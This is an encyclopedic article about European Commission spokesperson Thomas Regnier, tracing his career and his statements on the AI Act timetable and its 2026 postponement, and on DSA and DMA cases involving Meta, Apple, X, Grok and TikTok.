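# Thomas Regnier, European Commission spokesperson for digital affairs

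## Education, career and the spokesperson's post

Thomas Regnier is a spokesperson for the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, which proposes EU laws and, in several fields, enforces them. He answers journalists' questions about its digital policy, including three laws that large technology companies watch closely: the AI Act on artificial intelligence, the Digital Services Act (DSA) on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on the market power of the largest platforms. His best-known answer came in July 2025, when he said the Commission would not pause the AI Act.

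A spokesperson holds no political office and has no vote on any of these laws.

### Education and early career

Little about Regnier's life before the Commission is public. The fullest account is *Thomas Regnier*, a profile on The Org, a commercial website that publishes organisation charts. The profile has no dates earlier than 2020. Neither Regnier nor the Commission appears to have published a CV that would confirm it, so the details below come only from that profile.

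Regnier earned a European Baccalaureate at the European School Brussels III, one of a network of multilingual schools that mainly serve the children of EU staff. He then earned a bachelor's degree in translation and interpreting from the Université libre de Bruxelles and a master's in political science and international relations. The master's may be from the same university, but the profile is unclear on this.

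Regnier's early jobs included a position at the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, and a journalism internship at Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency that covers the EU institutions. Regnier then became a communication officer at the Europe Direct Contact Centre, answering the public's questions about the EU in several languages. The outsourcing company Serco employed the centre's staff.

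Regnier joined the Commission in October 2020.

### From the digital economy to technological sovereignty

It is unclear when Regnier became a spokesperson. The Org lists Regnier as joining the Commission in October 2020 and mentions two spokesperson roles there, but dates neither, so Regnier may have started in another job. Many people in services like the Spokesperson's Service, the Commission's press department, start as press officers, who work under the spokespersons on narrower sets of topics, but it is not known whether Regnier did.

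The earliest official record is a European Commission staff page from July 2024, which lists Regnier's responsibilities as the digital economy and research and innovation but gives no job title. Those areas match one of the two spokesperson roles in The Org's profile, "digital economy, research, and innovation", so he was probably already a spokesperson by then. The title appears in the Commission's list of press contacts from the end of December 2024.

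When Ursula von der Leyen's second term as Commission President began at the start of December 2024, Paula Pinho replaced Eric Mamer as chief spokesperson. Pinho is a Portuguese lawyer who had been a director in the Commission's energy department. The Brussels Times' *Change of guard* (2024) relayed a Politico report that the number of spokespersons might fall from 17 to 14. The December list has 13 names: Pinho, two deputies and ten others.

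Regnier's portfolio on that list was tech sovereignty, defence, space and research. "Tech sovereignty" is the Commission's term for reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and the digital laws now came under that heading. Defence and space had been added to his areas of July 2024. Competition, the internal market and industrial strategy went to a colleague, Lea Zuber.

It is less clear how much of this portfolio Regnier still held at the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Press Inquiries* page for defence industry and space still listed Regnier as spokesperson in May 2026. That page covers only one department, so its omission of digital policy is little evidence of whether Regnier still handled it. No later official list sets out the full division of work.

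### Who decides what a spokesperson says

The Spokesperson's Service is part of the Commission's communication department. *EU Whoiswho* (2025), the official staff directory from the Publications Office of the European Union, lists Pinho as head of the service and Arianna Podesta and Olof Gill as deputies.

The Spokesperson's Service works under the President's political authority and speaks for both the President and the entire Commission, as the Commission explained to national governments in January 2020 (General Secretariat of the Council, *Presentation by the European Commission*, 2020). It speaks for the entire Commission because the commissioners, one from each EU country, make decisions as a single body called the College and are all responsible for them. For the same reason, von der Leyen said in the European Commission's *Working Methods* (2019) that each department should be loyal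 to the College, even though it reports to a commissioner.

Regnier's digital brief overlaps most with the work of Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, but Regnier is not Virkkunen's personal spokesperson. Regnier's brief also includes defence and space, which belong to another commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, and research, which belongs to Ekaterina Zaharieva. Democracy is in Virkkunen's title, but in December 2024 a different spokesperson, Stefan De Keersmaecker, covered it.

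Virkkunen also has a communication adviser in her cabinet, the private office that each commissioner has. In June 2026 the European Commission listed Anniina Iskanius as the cabinet member responsible for media relations and contact with the Spokesperson's Service. According to the 2020 slides, a cabinet's communication adviser coordinates the commissioner's political communication in close cooperation with the spokespersons. Another member of Virkkunen's cabinet, Werner Stengg, covered the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA.

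This division of labour suggests how an answer about the AI Act is usually produced: the department that administers the law supplies the facts, Virkkunen's cabinet has a say in the political message, and the spokesperson delivers a line that has to represent the whole College. Mamer acknowledged the dependence on the departments at the outgoing team's last press conference, in November 2024. "We are only as good as the services behind us," he told reporters, conceding that the service had not always been as fast or as detailed as the media wanted.

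In a news story, "Regnier said" nearly always introduces the Commission's position on that day, so it is poor evidence of what Regnier himself thinks. According to The Brussels Times, part of a spokesperson's role is to defend the Commission, which can lead to less straightforward replies or none. Reporters had grown tired of this by the time the team changed. Table.Media's *Press room dynamics* (2024) described their hopes for more useful answers and less lecturing, under a headline that already criticized the new team for ambiguity.

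### The midday briefing

The most visible part of the job is the midday briefing, the Commission's regular press conference, held on weekdays in the press room of the Berlaymont, its headquarters in Brussels. Under the format the Commission described in 2020, the chief spokesperson chairs, journalists ask questions on the record, and the EU's television service broadcasts the session live. On some days, a read-out of a meeting of the commissioners replaces the briefing.

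The European Commission's *EC Midday press briefing of 08/10/2026* (2026) runs to 59 minutes in 12 clips, on subjects ranging from oil refineries to Kosovo to a laboratory incident in Russia. Two clips are about AI. In one, reporters asked about chatbots, privacy and advertising. In the other, they asked about the annual State of the Union address and a coming discussion between the Commission and the main AI laboratories.

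An exchange that day on a subject outside Regnier's portfolio shows how the format works. A reporter from Lithuania's national broadcaster asked why the EU's diplomatic service had withdrawn its support from a conference on disinformation. The chair passed the question to a colleague, who described the EU's general policy on foreign interference before saying that the organisers had framed some discussions in a way that did not align with official EU positions. When the reporter asked which panel was the problem, the colleague began by repeating that reason. Such answers keep the message consistent, as intended, but often tell the reporter little more than the first reply did.

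The European Commission's *Press services and accreditation* requires journalists seeking annual accreditation to live in Belgium and earn most of their income from journalism. Publications of think tanks, interest groups and campaigning organisations do not qualify. The Commission may admit up to ten journalists without accreditation to a briefing online, but it does not guarantee that they can ask questions. The people questioning Regnier in the press room are therefore mostly Brussels correspondents, and everyone else relies on their reports or on the recording.

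Much of the service's work happens outside the press conferences, which Mamer called "only the tip of the ice berg". He said that the service answered hundreds of questions every day. It also organises technical briefings, at which senior officials explain a file anonymously or off the record. Many of the statements attributed to a spokesperson presumably began as replies to a single news outlet, and there is no public video to check the wording of those replies.

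### The three laws in the digital portfolio

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans the riskiest practices, such as social scoring, or emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or credit scoring that decides who gets a loan, remain legal but must meet strict requirements because their errors can seriously harm people. Systems with limited risk mostly face transparency duties, and the many remaining systems face almost none. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess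 and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The legislators staggered these obligations. Under the law as they adopted it in 2024, the timetable was as follows.

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with almost no obligations yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models |
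| 2 August 2026 | Rules for most high-risk systems; transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

Two features of this calendar matter for Regnier's later statements about it. First, providers of general-purpose models had to meet their obligations for a full year before the Commission could fine them. That year ended on schedule on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gave the same date for the start of enforcement by the Commission and national authorities. Second, the high-risk rules, which were the most burdensome part for ordinary companies, were scheduled late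 enough that opponents had time to fight them. They did not start on the original date because the EU amended the Act first. The Council, which represents the national governments, gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Digital Services Act governs how online services handle illegal content and risks to their users. Other EU and national laws define what is illegal. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal content and must explain why they remove a post or suspend an account. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. Each year, these companies must assess whether their services contribute to broader harms, such as harm to minors or elections, and act to reduce the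 risks they find. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission supervises these duties directly and can fine the companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National authorities oversee most smaller services. The act has applied in full since February 2024.

The Digital Markets Act deals with the economic power of "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers, such as a dominant app store, search engine or messaging service. The Commission designates gatekeepers mainly by size. The law presumes that a company is one if, among other things, one of its core services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals' products, and they must let app developers tell customers about cheaper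 offers elsewhere. The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

Under all three laws, the Commission is a regulator with cases against named companies, and a spokesperson's remark about one of them can bear on an ongoing investigation. Responsibility within the Commission is also sometimes split between departments. The AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, and two directorates for online platforms belong to the digital department. The competition department has its own digital platforms directorate and shares the work on the DMA. Competition was in Zuber's portfolio in December 2024, so a question about a gatekeeper could reasonably have gone to either spokesperson.

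## Defending the AI Act timetable, and its later revision

By the summer of 2025, dozens of companies and several EU governments wanted the Commission to postpone obligations in the AI Act, which legislators had already adopted. This kind of delay is known in Brussels as "stopping the clock". Regnier refused in July 2025. A year later, the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

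### The campaign for a pause

Most complaints were about missing documents, not the aims of the law. Companies that build high-risk systems can follow harmonised technical standards, and regulators then presume that the systems comply. Those standards were late, and so was the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that helps providers show they are meeting their obligations. The code was due in May 2025, but the Commission still had not published it at the start of July, a month before the obligations began.

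Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025, proposed delaying the Act wherever standards were unavailable, according to Bertuzzi's *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (2025). Ministers discussed the idea in Luxembourg on 6 June. The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted another two years for some parts of the Act that did not yet apply. Germany's Karsten Wildberger was open to later deadlines because standards were missing, heise online's *AI Regulation* reported. Virkkunen told the meeting that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...", according to *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

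The EU can delay a law by passing a short amending law that changes the dates and leaves the rest alone, and it had done so before. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) cited the EU's one-year postponement of its deforestation rules in 2024. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) noted that the EU had since also postponed companies' sustainability reporting and due diligence duties.

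On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The letter covered the obligations for general-purpose models due in August and the high-risk rules due a year later. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas, as well as Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models that the August obligations would bind directly.

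The executives blamed "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations" but did not dispute the Act's principles. They argued that a postponement would show investors that Europe put the quality of its rules ahead of speed. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* quotes them as asking the Commission to "propose" a pause. They were asking for a new bill, since the Commission cannot suspend a law by itself.

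### The case against delay

Civil society groups set out their objections most fully on 9 July, five days after Regnier's answer, in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The other signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and several law professors.

Companies wanted a delay because the standards were late, but the signatories argued that industry was mainly responsible for the lateness because it had so much influence over the standard-setting process. The European Commission probably also contributed to the standards' delay. It asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and did not update that request to match the final text until June 2025.

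The signatories also distrusted "targeted" changes. They thought the Commission's first omnibus, a bill that amends several laws at once, had gone far beyond simplification and weakened the EU's corporate sustainability laws. They saw no credible evidence that the AI Act needed similar changes and asked for a full impact assessment before any proposal.

The IAPP reported that the Irish MEP Michael McNamara called a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would make the Act lose momentum.

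### The answer of 4 July 2025

The day after the executives' letter, a Bloomberg reporter asked at the midday briefing whether the Commission had anything new on the Act's timing, and when it would say yes or no to stopping the clock. The European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) includes a software-generated transcript of the exchange, which has obvious errors such as "MTA" for Meta and sentences that run into each other. Foo's Reuters article, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025), has a cleaner version of the central passage.

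Regnier acknowledged the many letters and press reports, then said, "Let me be as clear as possible. There is no stop the clock ..."

Regnier explained that the legal text set the dates, and he listed those for the bans, general-purpose models and high-risk "models" (the Act's term is "systems"). He said that Parliament and the Council had adopted the text and that the Commission's duty was to enforce it. "There's very little we can do about it," he said of the text and its deadlines.

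The rest of the answer was about what the Commission could do within those limits. Regnier offered three things.

- **The code of practice.** The Commission would present it within days and was willing to discuss when it would take effect. The transcript is garbled here, but the IAPP also understood him to mean that the end of 2025 was under consideration.
- **The simplification package.** Companies worried about administrative burdens could raise them in the omnibus planned for later in the year.
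- **A help desk.** According to the transcript, Regnier said that the Commission had already established an AI Act service desk. In a LinkedIn post about the briefing, the IAPP reported, he described it as still being set up. It had a web address by November, when the European Commission cited it in its proposal to amend the Act.

Because the code is voluntary, the offer to delay its start would not have postponed any legal obligation. A delay could even have made things harder for providers, who would have had to comply from August without the document meant to help them show compliance. When the Bloomberg reporter asked what "implementation" of the code meant in practice, Regnier replied that providers would be able to sign it and that the date by which signatories committed to it was open for discussion.

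He closed by asking everyone to "pull in the same direction" and make Europe an "AI continent". He cited 76 applications from 16 member states to host AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) as evidence of progress.

### The questions Regnier did not settle

A second reporter brought up an interview that Virkkunen had given Politico that week. According to the reporter, she had said that the standards would be ready the next month, that the Commission would decide on a pause the next month, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The reporter said the first claim was wrong, because nobody expected final standards before the summer of 2026, and asked whether Regnier confirmed the other two.

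Regnier confirmed what Virkkunen had said "in the sense that" she was in touch with industry and listening to its concerns. He said the standards "will be ready when they will be ready", adding that the Commission did not write them and that he had no exact timeline.

The reporter asked again whether there would be a decision next month. The reply was that if Virkkunen said "they" would be ready next month, "we'll take it from there". This concerned standards and left the question about the decision unanswered.

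RCR Wireless reported that Virkkunen would decide by the end of August whether to pause the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready, which is hard to reconcile with Regnier's flat "there is no pause". Other Commission statements left more room. In May, an unnamed spokesperson had said that all options were open for the omnibus, according to Table.Briefings' *Commission on the AI Act* (2025). The IAPP's report on the July briefing quoted a spokesperson other than Regnier telling Euractiv much the same. Agence Europe's headline on the refusal to pause added the words "at this stage".

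The Commission's full position in July 2025 was therefore that it had no pause to announce but had not ruled one out. Regnier stated the first part very firmly but only implied the second by mentioning the omnibus.

### From "no pause" to "a reflection"

The code appeared later in July, and the general-purpose obligations began on schedule in August. By then the argument was mostly about the high-risk rules.

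For a while the Commission defended the timetable, with small qualifications. On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a Parliament committee that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). That wording left room for a partial one. The next day, Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025) reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay even as the Commission weighed whether to propose one. In early October the Commission still had not decided, and Bertuzzi, in *EU keeps buying time on AI Act's potential pause* (2025), expected a decision in November.

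Governments kept pushing for a regulatory pause. Denmark had taken over the Council presidency in July, and its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, saw no point in rules that companies could not yet comply with. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she said in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

Regnier's wording had changed by 7 November. He told reporters that the Commission was "hearing concerns from the industry and from our member states" and that the package due on 19 November "would be the appropriate framework to address some of these concerns". He said that the Commission had not made a decision but that "a reflection is of course ongoing", according to AFP's *EU eyes tweaks to AI law to heed tech industry 'concerns'* (2025).

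In July, Regnier had also mentioned industry's concerns and the omnibus. But he presented the omnibus as a place to discuss administrative burdens, and said the Commission could do very little about the deadlines. In November, he did not repeat that the deadlines were fixed.

Reporters also asked about the United States, where the Trump administration and large technology companies wanted softer EU rules. "We are fully behind the AI Act," Regnier said, and "no pressure from anywhere will impact us". He added that a third country could not decide how the EU legislates, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). His claim about pressure is hard to take literally, since he had just said that the Commission was considering changes because companies and governments had complained, but it may have been true of pressure from Washington.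 The Commission later gave only European reasons, though this does not show that American pressure had no effect.

Even then, the outcome was unclear to outsiders. On 10 November, Table.Briefings' *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on a draft that did not move the AI dates, possibly because the AI amendments were in a separate bill. Two days later, Virkkunen announced "targeted amendments" to the Act, as Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025) reported.

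### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules when standards and other compliance tools were available, instead of on a fixed date, as Niestadt (2026) explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI* for the European Parliament's research service. Once the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready, companies would have had six months for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and twelve months for high-risk AI in regulated products. Even without the tools, the rules would have applied to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

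The Commission presented these amendments as minor modifications, not a step backwards. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* judged this effort "not particularly successful". The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were "technical in nature". Yet it estimated that the new high-risk dates alone would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, a large effect for a technical change. The civil society groups had asked for an impact assessment in July, among other things.

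Reactions were similar to those in the summer. BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". The technology lobby group CCIA Europe welcomed the delay and wanted more. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, said another cause of the delay was that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. All three views appear in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

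Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. They dropped the link to standards and turned the two latest possible dates into fixed ones, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for fixed dates. SMEunited, which represents smaller businesses, had wanted the link because the standards might not be ready by a fixed date.

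Parliament voted for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 16 June, and the Council did so on 29 June. The two institutions signed it on 8 July and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply. The reasons given in its recitals are late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

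The postponement also lets more high-risk systems qualify for an exemption that was already in the original Act. Systems on the market before the rules start don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, which the recitals call a "grace period". A company can start selling a hiring tool in early 2027 and keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

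The civil society groups had predicted that a targeted bill would grow broader, and to some extent it did. The amendments soften the duty to ensure staff understand AI, and they move machinery largely out of the Act and under its own safety law. But legislators rejected a Commission plan to let some providers skip registration, and they added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

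The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that these changes were too limited, "more cosmetic than real", and mainly bought Brussels time.

### The July statement against the outcome

Regnier named three dates in July 2025. The amended Act keeps two of them.

| Obligation | Regnier, July 2025 | Date after the 2026 amendments |
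|---|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices | Since February 2025 | Unchanged, with the new ban added from 2 December 2026 |
| Obligations for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | August 2026 | 2 December 2027, 16 months later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Not mentioned | 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned |

The executives had wanted a two-year delay to both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules. The revision did not delay the general-purpose rules, and it delayed the high-risk rules by between twelve and sixteen months.

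The July answer can be read as an accurate account of the law that day. No pause existed, the dates were binding, and neither a spokesperson nor the Commission could change them alone. *"No Pause" for the EU AI Act?*, an article by the compliance company Dastra updated in August 2026, takes roughly this view, saying that the statement reflected the Commission's position at the time and that the legislative process then changed the dates. Regnier could hardly have announced a postponement that the commissioners had not agreed on. Nothing in the public record suggests that they had secretly agreed on one, and the reports from October suggest that they had not.

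The other reading is that Regnier gave companies an assurance and the Commission then undid it. The executives knew that the deadlines were law. They had asked the Commission to propose a new law, which it had the power to do, and governments had been discussing that option for a month, so "There's very little we can do about it" was a poor answer. Less than five months later, the Commission did what they had asked, at least for the high-risk rules.

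Regnier described the law accurately, apart from the slip about "models" and the omission of the later date for products. But he made the current legal deadlines sound like settled policy, when the commissioner in charge had said publicly that the policy was still open. There may have been a good reason for that. If the Commission had hinted at a delay in July, companies and national authorities might have stopped preparing, including for the August 2025 obligations that did go ahead. A company selling recruitment software still had to plan for August 2026 because that was the legal deadline, and Regnier's July answer did not mention that the date might move.

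## Statements on platform law and technological sovereignty

Apart from those on the AI Act, most of Regnier's widely reported statements concern large American companies. From August 2025, many were also replies to US government objections that the EU's digital laws restrict speech and target American firms, both of which he denied.

### Meta and the digital age of majority

At the briefing on 4 July 2025 where Regnier refused to pause the AI Act, a reporter also asked about Meta, which wanted the EU to set a common "digital majority age", below which children would need a parent's consent to use services such as social media.

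According to the European Commission's transcript, Regnier had no particular comment on "Meta's decision to impose a so-called EU-wide social media ban", because "this is not Meta's competence". He said Meta's job was to comply with EU digital law, including its safeguards for minors. The main safeguard is Article 28 of the DSA, which requires platforms open to minors to protect their privacy and safety.

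A reporter asked what the Commission thought of a rule Meta had proposed. Regnier did not give a view, and instead pointed to a pilot project on age verification and a set of guidelines, both due that month. Von der Leyen held a press conference on the EU's age verification app on 15 April 2026, according to a photo caption in *EU reveals new plans to cut reliance on US and Chinese tech* (Hale, 2026).

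### Trump's tariff threat and the censorship claim

On 25 August 2025, Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose regulations harmed American technology. He did not name the EU, SpaceDaily reported, but the threat came days after the EU and the US published details of a trade deal. The US State Department told Euronews (2025) that it was watching "increasing censorship in Europe with great concern".

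Reporters spent most of the next day's briefing on the threat. In the software-generated transcript of the European Commission's *EC Midday press briefing of 26/08/2025* (2025), Regnier says the Commission can "firmly rebut" the claim that it targets US companies. He says the DSA and the DMA apply to every company operating in the EU, wherever it is established. As evidence, he names the last three DSA enforcement decisions, which concerned AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, all companies with Chinese roots.

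The examples were selective. Recent DMA decisions had gone against Apple and Meta, as Regnier mentioned later in the briefing. The Commission had not yet found any company in breach of the DSA in a final decision, and its first such finding, in December, was against an American company.

On censorship, Regnier said that platforms make more than 99% of content moderation decisions in the EU on their own initiative, under their own terms and conditions. The Commission was also investigating whether Meta removed too much content. The 99% figure is good evidence against the claim that European officials order deletions post by post, but weaker evidence against the claim that the DSA causes censorship indirectly. A platform that fears a large fine may write stricter terms, and removals under those terms would still count towards the 99%.

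Later that week, Regnier called the allegations "nonsense" at another briefing and, on 28 August, "complete nonsense" on LinkedIn, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. At the briefing he asked the journalists whether they felt censored. He also said that in the second half of 2024, users had challenged 160 million removal decisions by TikTok and Meta, and that 35% of those removals turned out to be unjustified. He credited the DSA, which gives users a right to contest removals. Some platforms already allowed appeals before the law existed, so not every restored post can be attributed to it.

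At the same briefing, Regnier addressed an invitation from the US House Judiciary Committee to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who helped draft the DSA. He said former commissioners do not represent the EU and need the Commission's permission to testify about their old work, citing the duty of professional secrecy in Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty. A reporter then asked why Virkkunen had posted a message for International Dog Day hours after Trump's threat but nothing about the threat. Regnier replied that one could talk a lot and do little, or be "a bit silent" and "act when you need to act".

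Reporters had also asked that week about possible US visa restrictions on officials who enforce the DSA. Regnier said the Commission would advise its staff once there was something concrete. In December the United States imposed travel bans on Breton and four other Europeans who had argued for stricter technology rules, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions will 'not silence the sovereignty' of Europeans, say EU Commissioner* (2025).

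### Apple's call to repeal the Digital Markets Act

Although competition was Zuber's area, Regnier also speaks on the DMA. In August 2025 he answered a question about Meta's appeal against a DMA decision, and a month later he gave the Commission's reply to Apple.

Apple (2025) had asked for the DMA's repeal in a submission dated 24 September to the Commission's first review of the law. Failing that, it wanted an independent European agency to take over enforcement from the Commission. Apple said the rules were delaying features for Europeans, such as live translation on AirPods, according to Naharnet's *Apple asks EU to scrap landmark digital competition law*. It also complained that the DMA "singles Apple out while leaving our competitors free", as TechRepublic's *Apple’s Feedback to EU Commission* reported.

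Regnier said the next day that the Commission had "absolutely no intention" of repealing the law. He said he was not surprised by Apple's "lobbying arguments" because the company had "consistently challenged every aspect of the DMA since it came into force", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission defends DMA ‘tooth and nail’*. His description of Apple's conduct is fair, but it does not address the company's argument that a politically led body should not enforce the law.

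In July 2026, Apple then lost a court challenge to the DMA's application to its iOS operating system and App Store, according to AFP's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). The following month it offered app developers new commercial terms, which ended the dispute that had led to a €500 million fine in April 2025. But Datta's *L'UE peine à bousculer les géants de la tech* reported that industry observers were asking whether the DMA had changed the market as much as legislators had hoped.

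### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The decision followed a two-year investigation and rested on three transparency duties, in Articles 25, 39 and 40 of the act. Chan (2025), in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, set out the breaches:

- **Blue checkmarks.** X sold the badge for $8 a month without meaningfully checking who was behind an account. Users could take it for proof of identity, which exposed them to scams.
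- **Advertising database.** Platforms must keep a searchable record of the ads they carry and who paid for them. Delays and design obstacles undermined X's.
- **Researchers' access.** X put up unnecessary barriers to public data that researchers need to study risks to users.

Regnier told the midday briefing that the Commission was "not targeting anyone, not targeting any company", and that the decision came from a democratic process. But US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people", and Brendan Carr, chair of the US communications regulator, said Europe had fined X "for being a successful U.S. tech company", according to Axios' *Trump allies back Elon Musk's X* (2025). X called the fine political censorship.

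None of the three breaches was a failure to remove posts, so the decision gives little support to the charge of censorship. The claim of bias is harder to test with a single fine, but on the same day the Commission closed a case about TikTok's advertising database without a fine, after TikTok promised changes. This suggests that the rule on ad databases did not apply only to American companies, and that willingness to change affected the outcome.

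### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X introduced a button for editing images with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. People used it to digitally undress women and children in photographs, including a 14-year-old actress.

Regnier's answer on 5 January 2026 is the bluntest of his reported statements. He said that X was offering a "spicy mode" and that some of the sexual images it produced resembled children. "This is not spicy. This is illegal. This is appalling. This is disgusting," he said. He recalled that the Commission had already questioned X about Grok's output on the Holocaust, and said of the company, "They will remember the fine that they have received from us back in December." The Record's *EU looking ‘very seriously’ at taking action against X over Grok* has the fullest version of these remarks.

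The statement was forceful but announced no action, and Stieffatre noted in *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors* that Regnier did not say whether any would follow. Regnier used "illegal" to describe the images, not X's conduct. The Commission had not yet opened a case on whether X had broken the DSA.

xAI had already said that it was working to fix flaws in the tool, according to Dawn's *EU says seriously looking into Musk's Grok AI over sexual deepfakes*. Over the next three weeks, the Commission and X responded to each other several times:

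- **8 January.** The Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, Rasmussen reported.
- **9 January.** X limited the image tool to paying subscribers. The Commission replied that this "doesn't change our fundamental issue", according to Agence Europe's *X’s restricting Grok AI to paying users “doesn’t change” fundamental issue*.
- **14 January.** X promised to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of women and children. Regnier said the Commission would assess the changes and, if they failed, would use "the full enforcement toolbox" of the DSA, as Foo (2026), in *EU will carefully assess X’s promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says*, reported.
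- **26 January.** The Commission opened a formal investigation, announced in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The investigation concerns the duties to assess and reduce risks under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission therefore has to examine what X did before and after it put Grok on the platform, as well as what Grok produced.

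The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found evidence on that point in X's own documents. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to Vergnolle, Grok generated at least 23,000 such images. The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. That week the EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, and Vergnolle questioned whether adding rules was better than enforcing the existing ones.

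### TikTok's design

Regnier also addressed child safety in an announcement on 6 February 2026. He said that "TikTok's addictive design is in breach of the Digital Services Act", then explained that this was the Commission's preliminary view, which TikTok could contest before any final decision. The features at issue were infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

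Regnier supported the finding with statistics in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026). He said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok. He also said that TikTok had 170 million users in the EU, most of them children. That cannot be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18. The finding does not depend on that claim, but it was careless to make it about a company under investigation.

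### The technological sovereignty package

By spring 2026, the dispute with Washington over laws already in force had spread to laws the Commission had not yet proposed. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, wrote on social media that the trade deal required both sides to remove non-tariff barriers. "Protectionist measures in upcoming EU tech sovereignty laws risk undermining our partnership," he wrote, and recommended deregulation and cooperation on AI and chips.

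Regnier replied on 7 May, "What is the issue? Europe needs to get its act together." He said Europe needs to act in the sectors essential to its future. "It's not about the United States, it's about Europe." Both statements appear in Agence Europe's *European Commission warns Trump administration* (2026).

The two sides read the trade deal differently. The Commission held that the deal did not cover its digital laws, and in August 2025 Regnier had called keeping them out of the talks "absolutely the right decision". But the joint statement on the deal mentioned unjustified digital trade barriers, and when a reporter asked that month whether the Commission would clarify the phrase, the spokespersons declined to discuss it. Puzder had been pressing the EU since March to discuss non-tariff barriers, which Steptoe's *The EU's upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade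 negotiations* interpreted as the DMA and the DSA.

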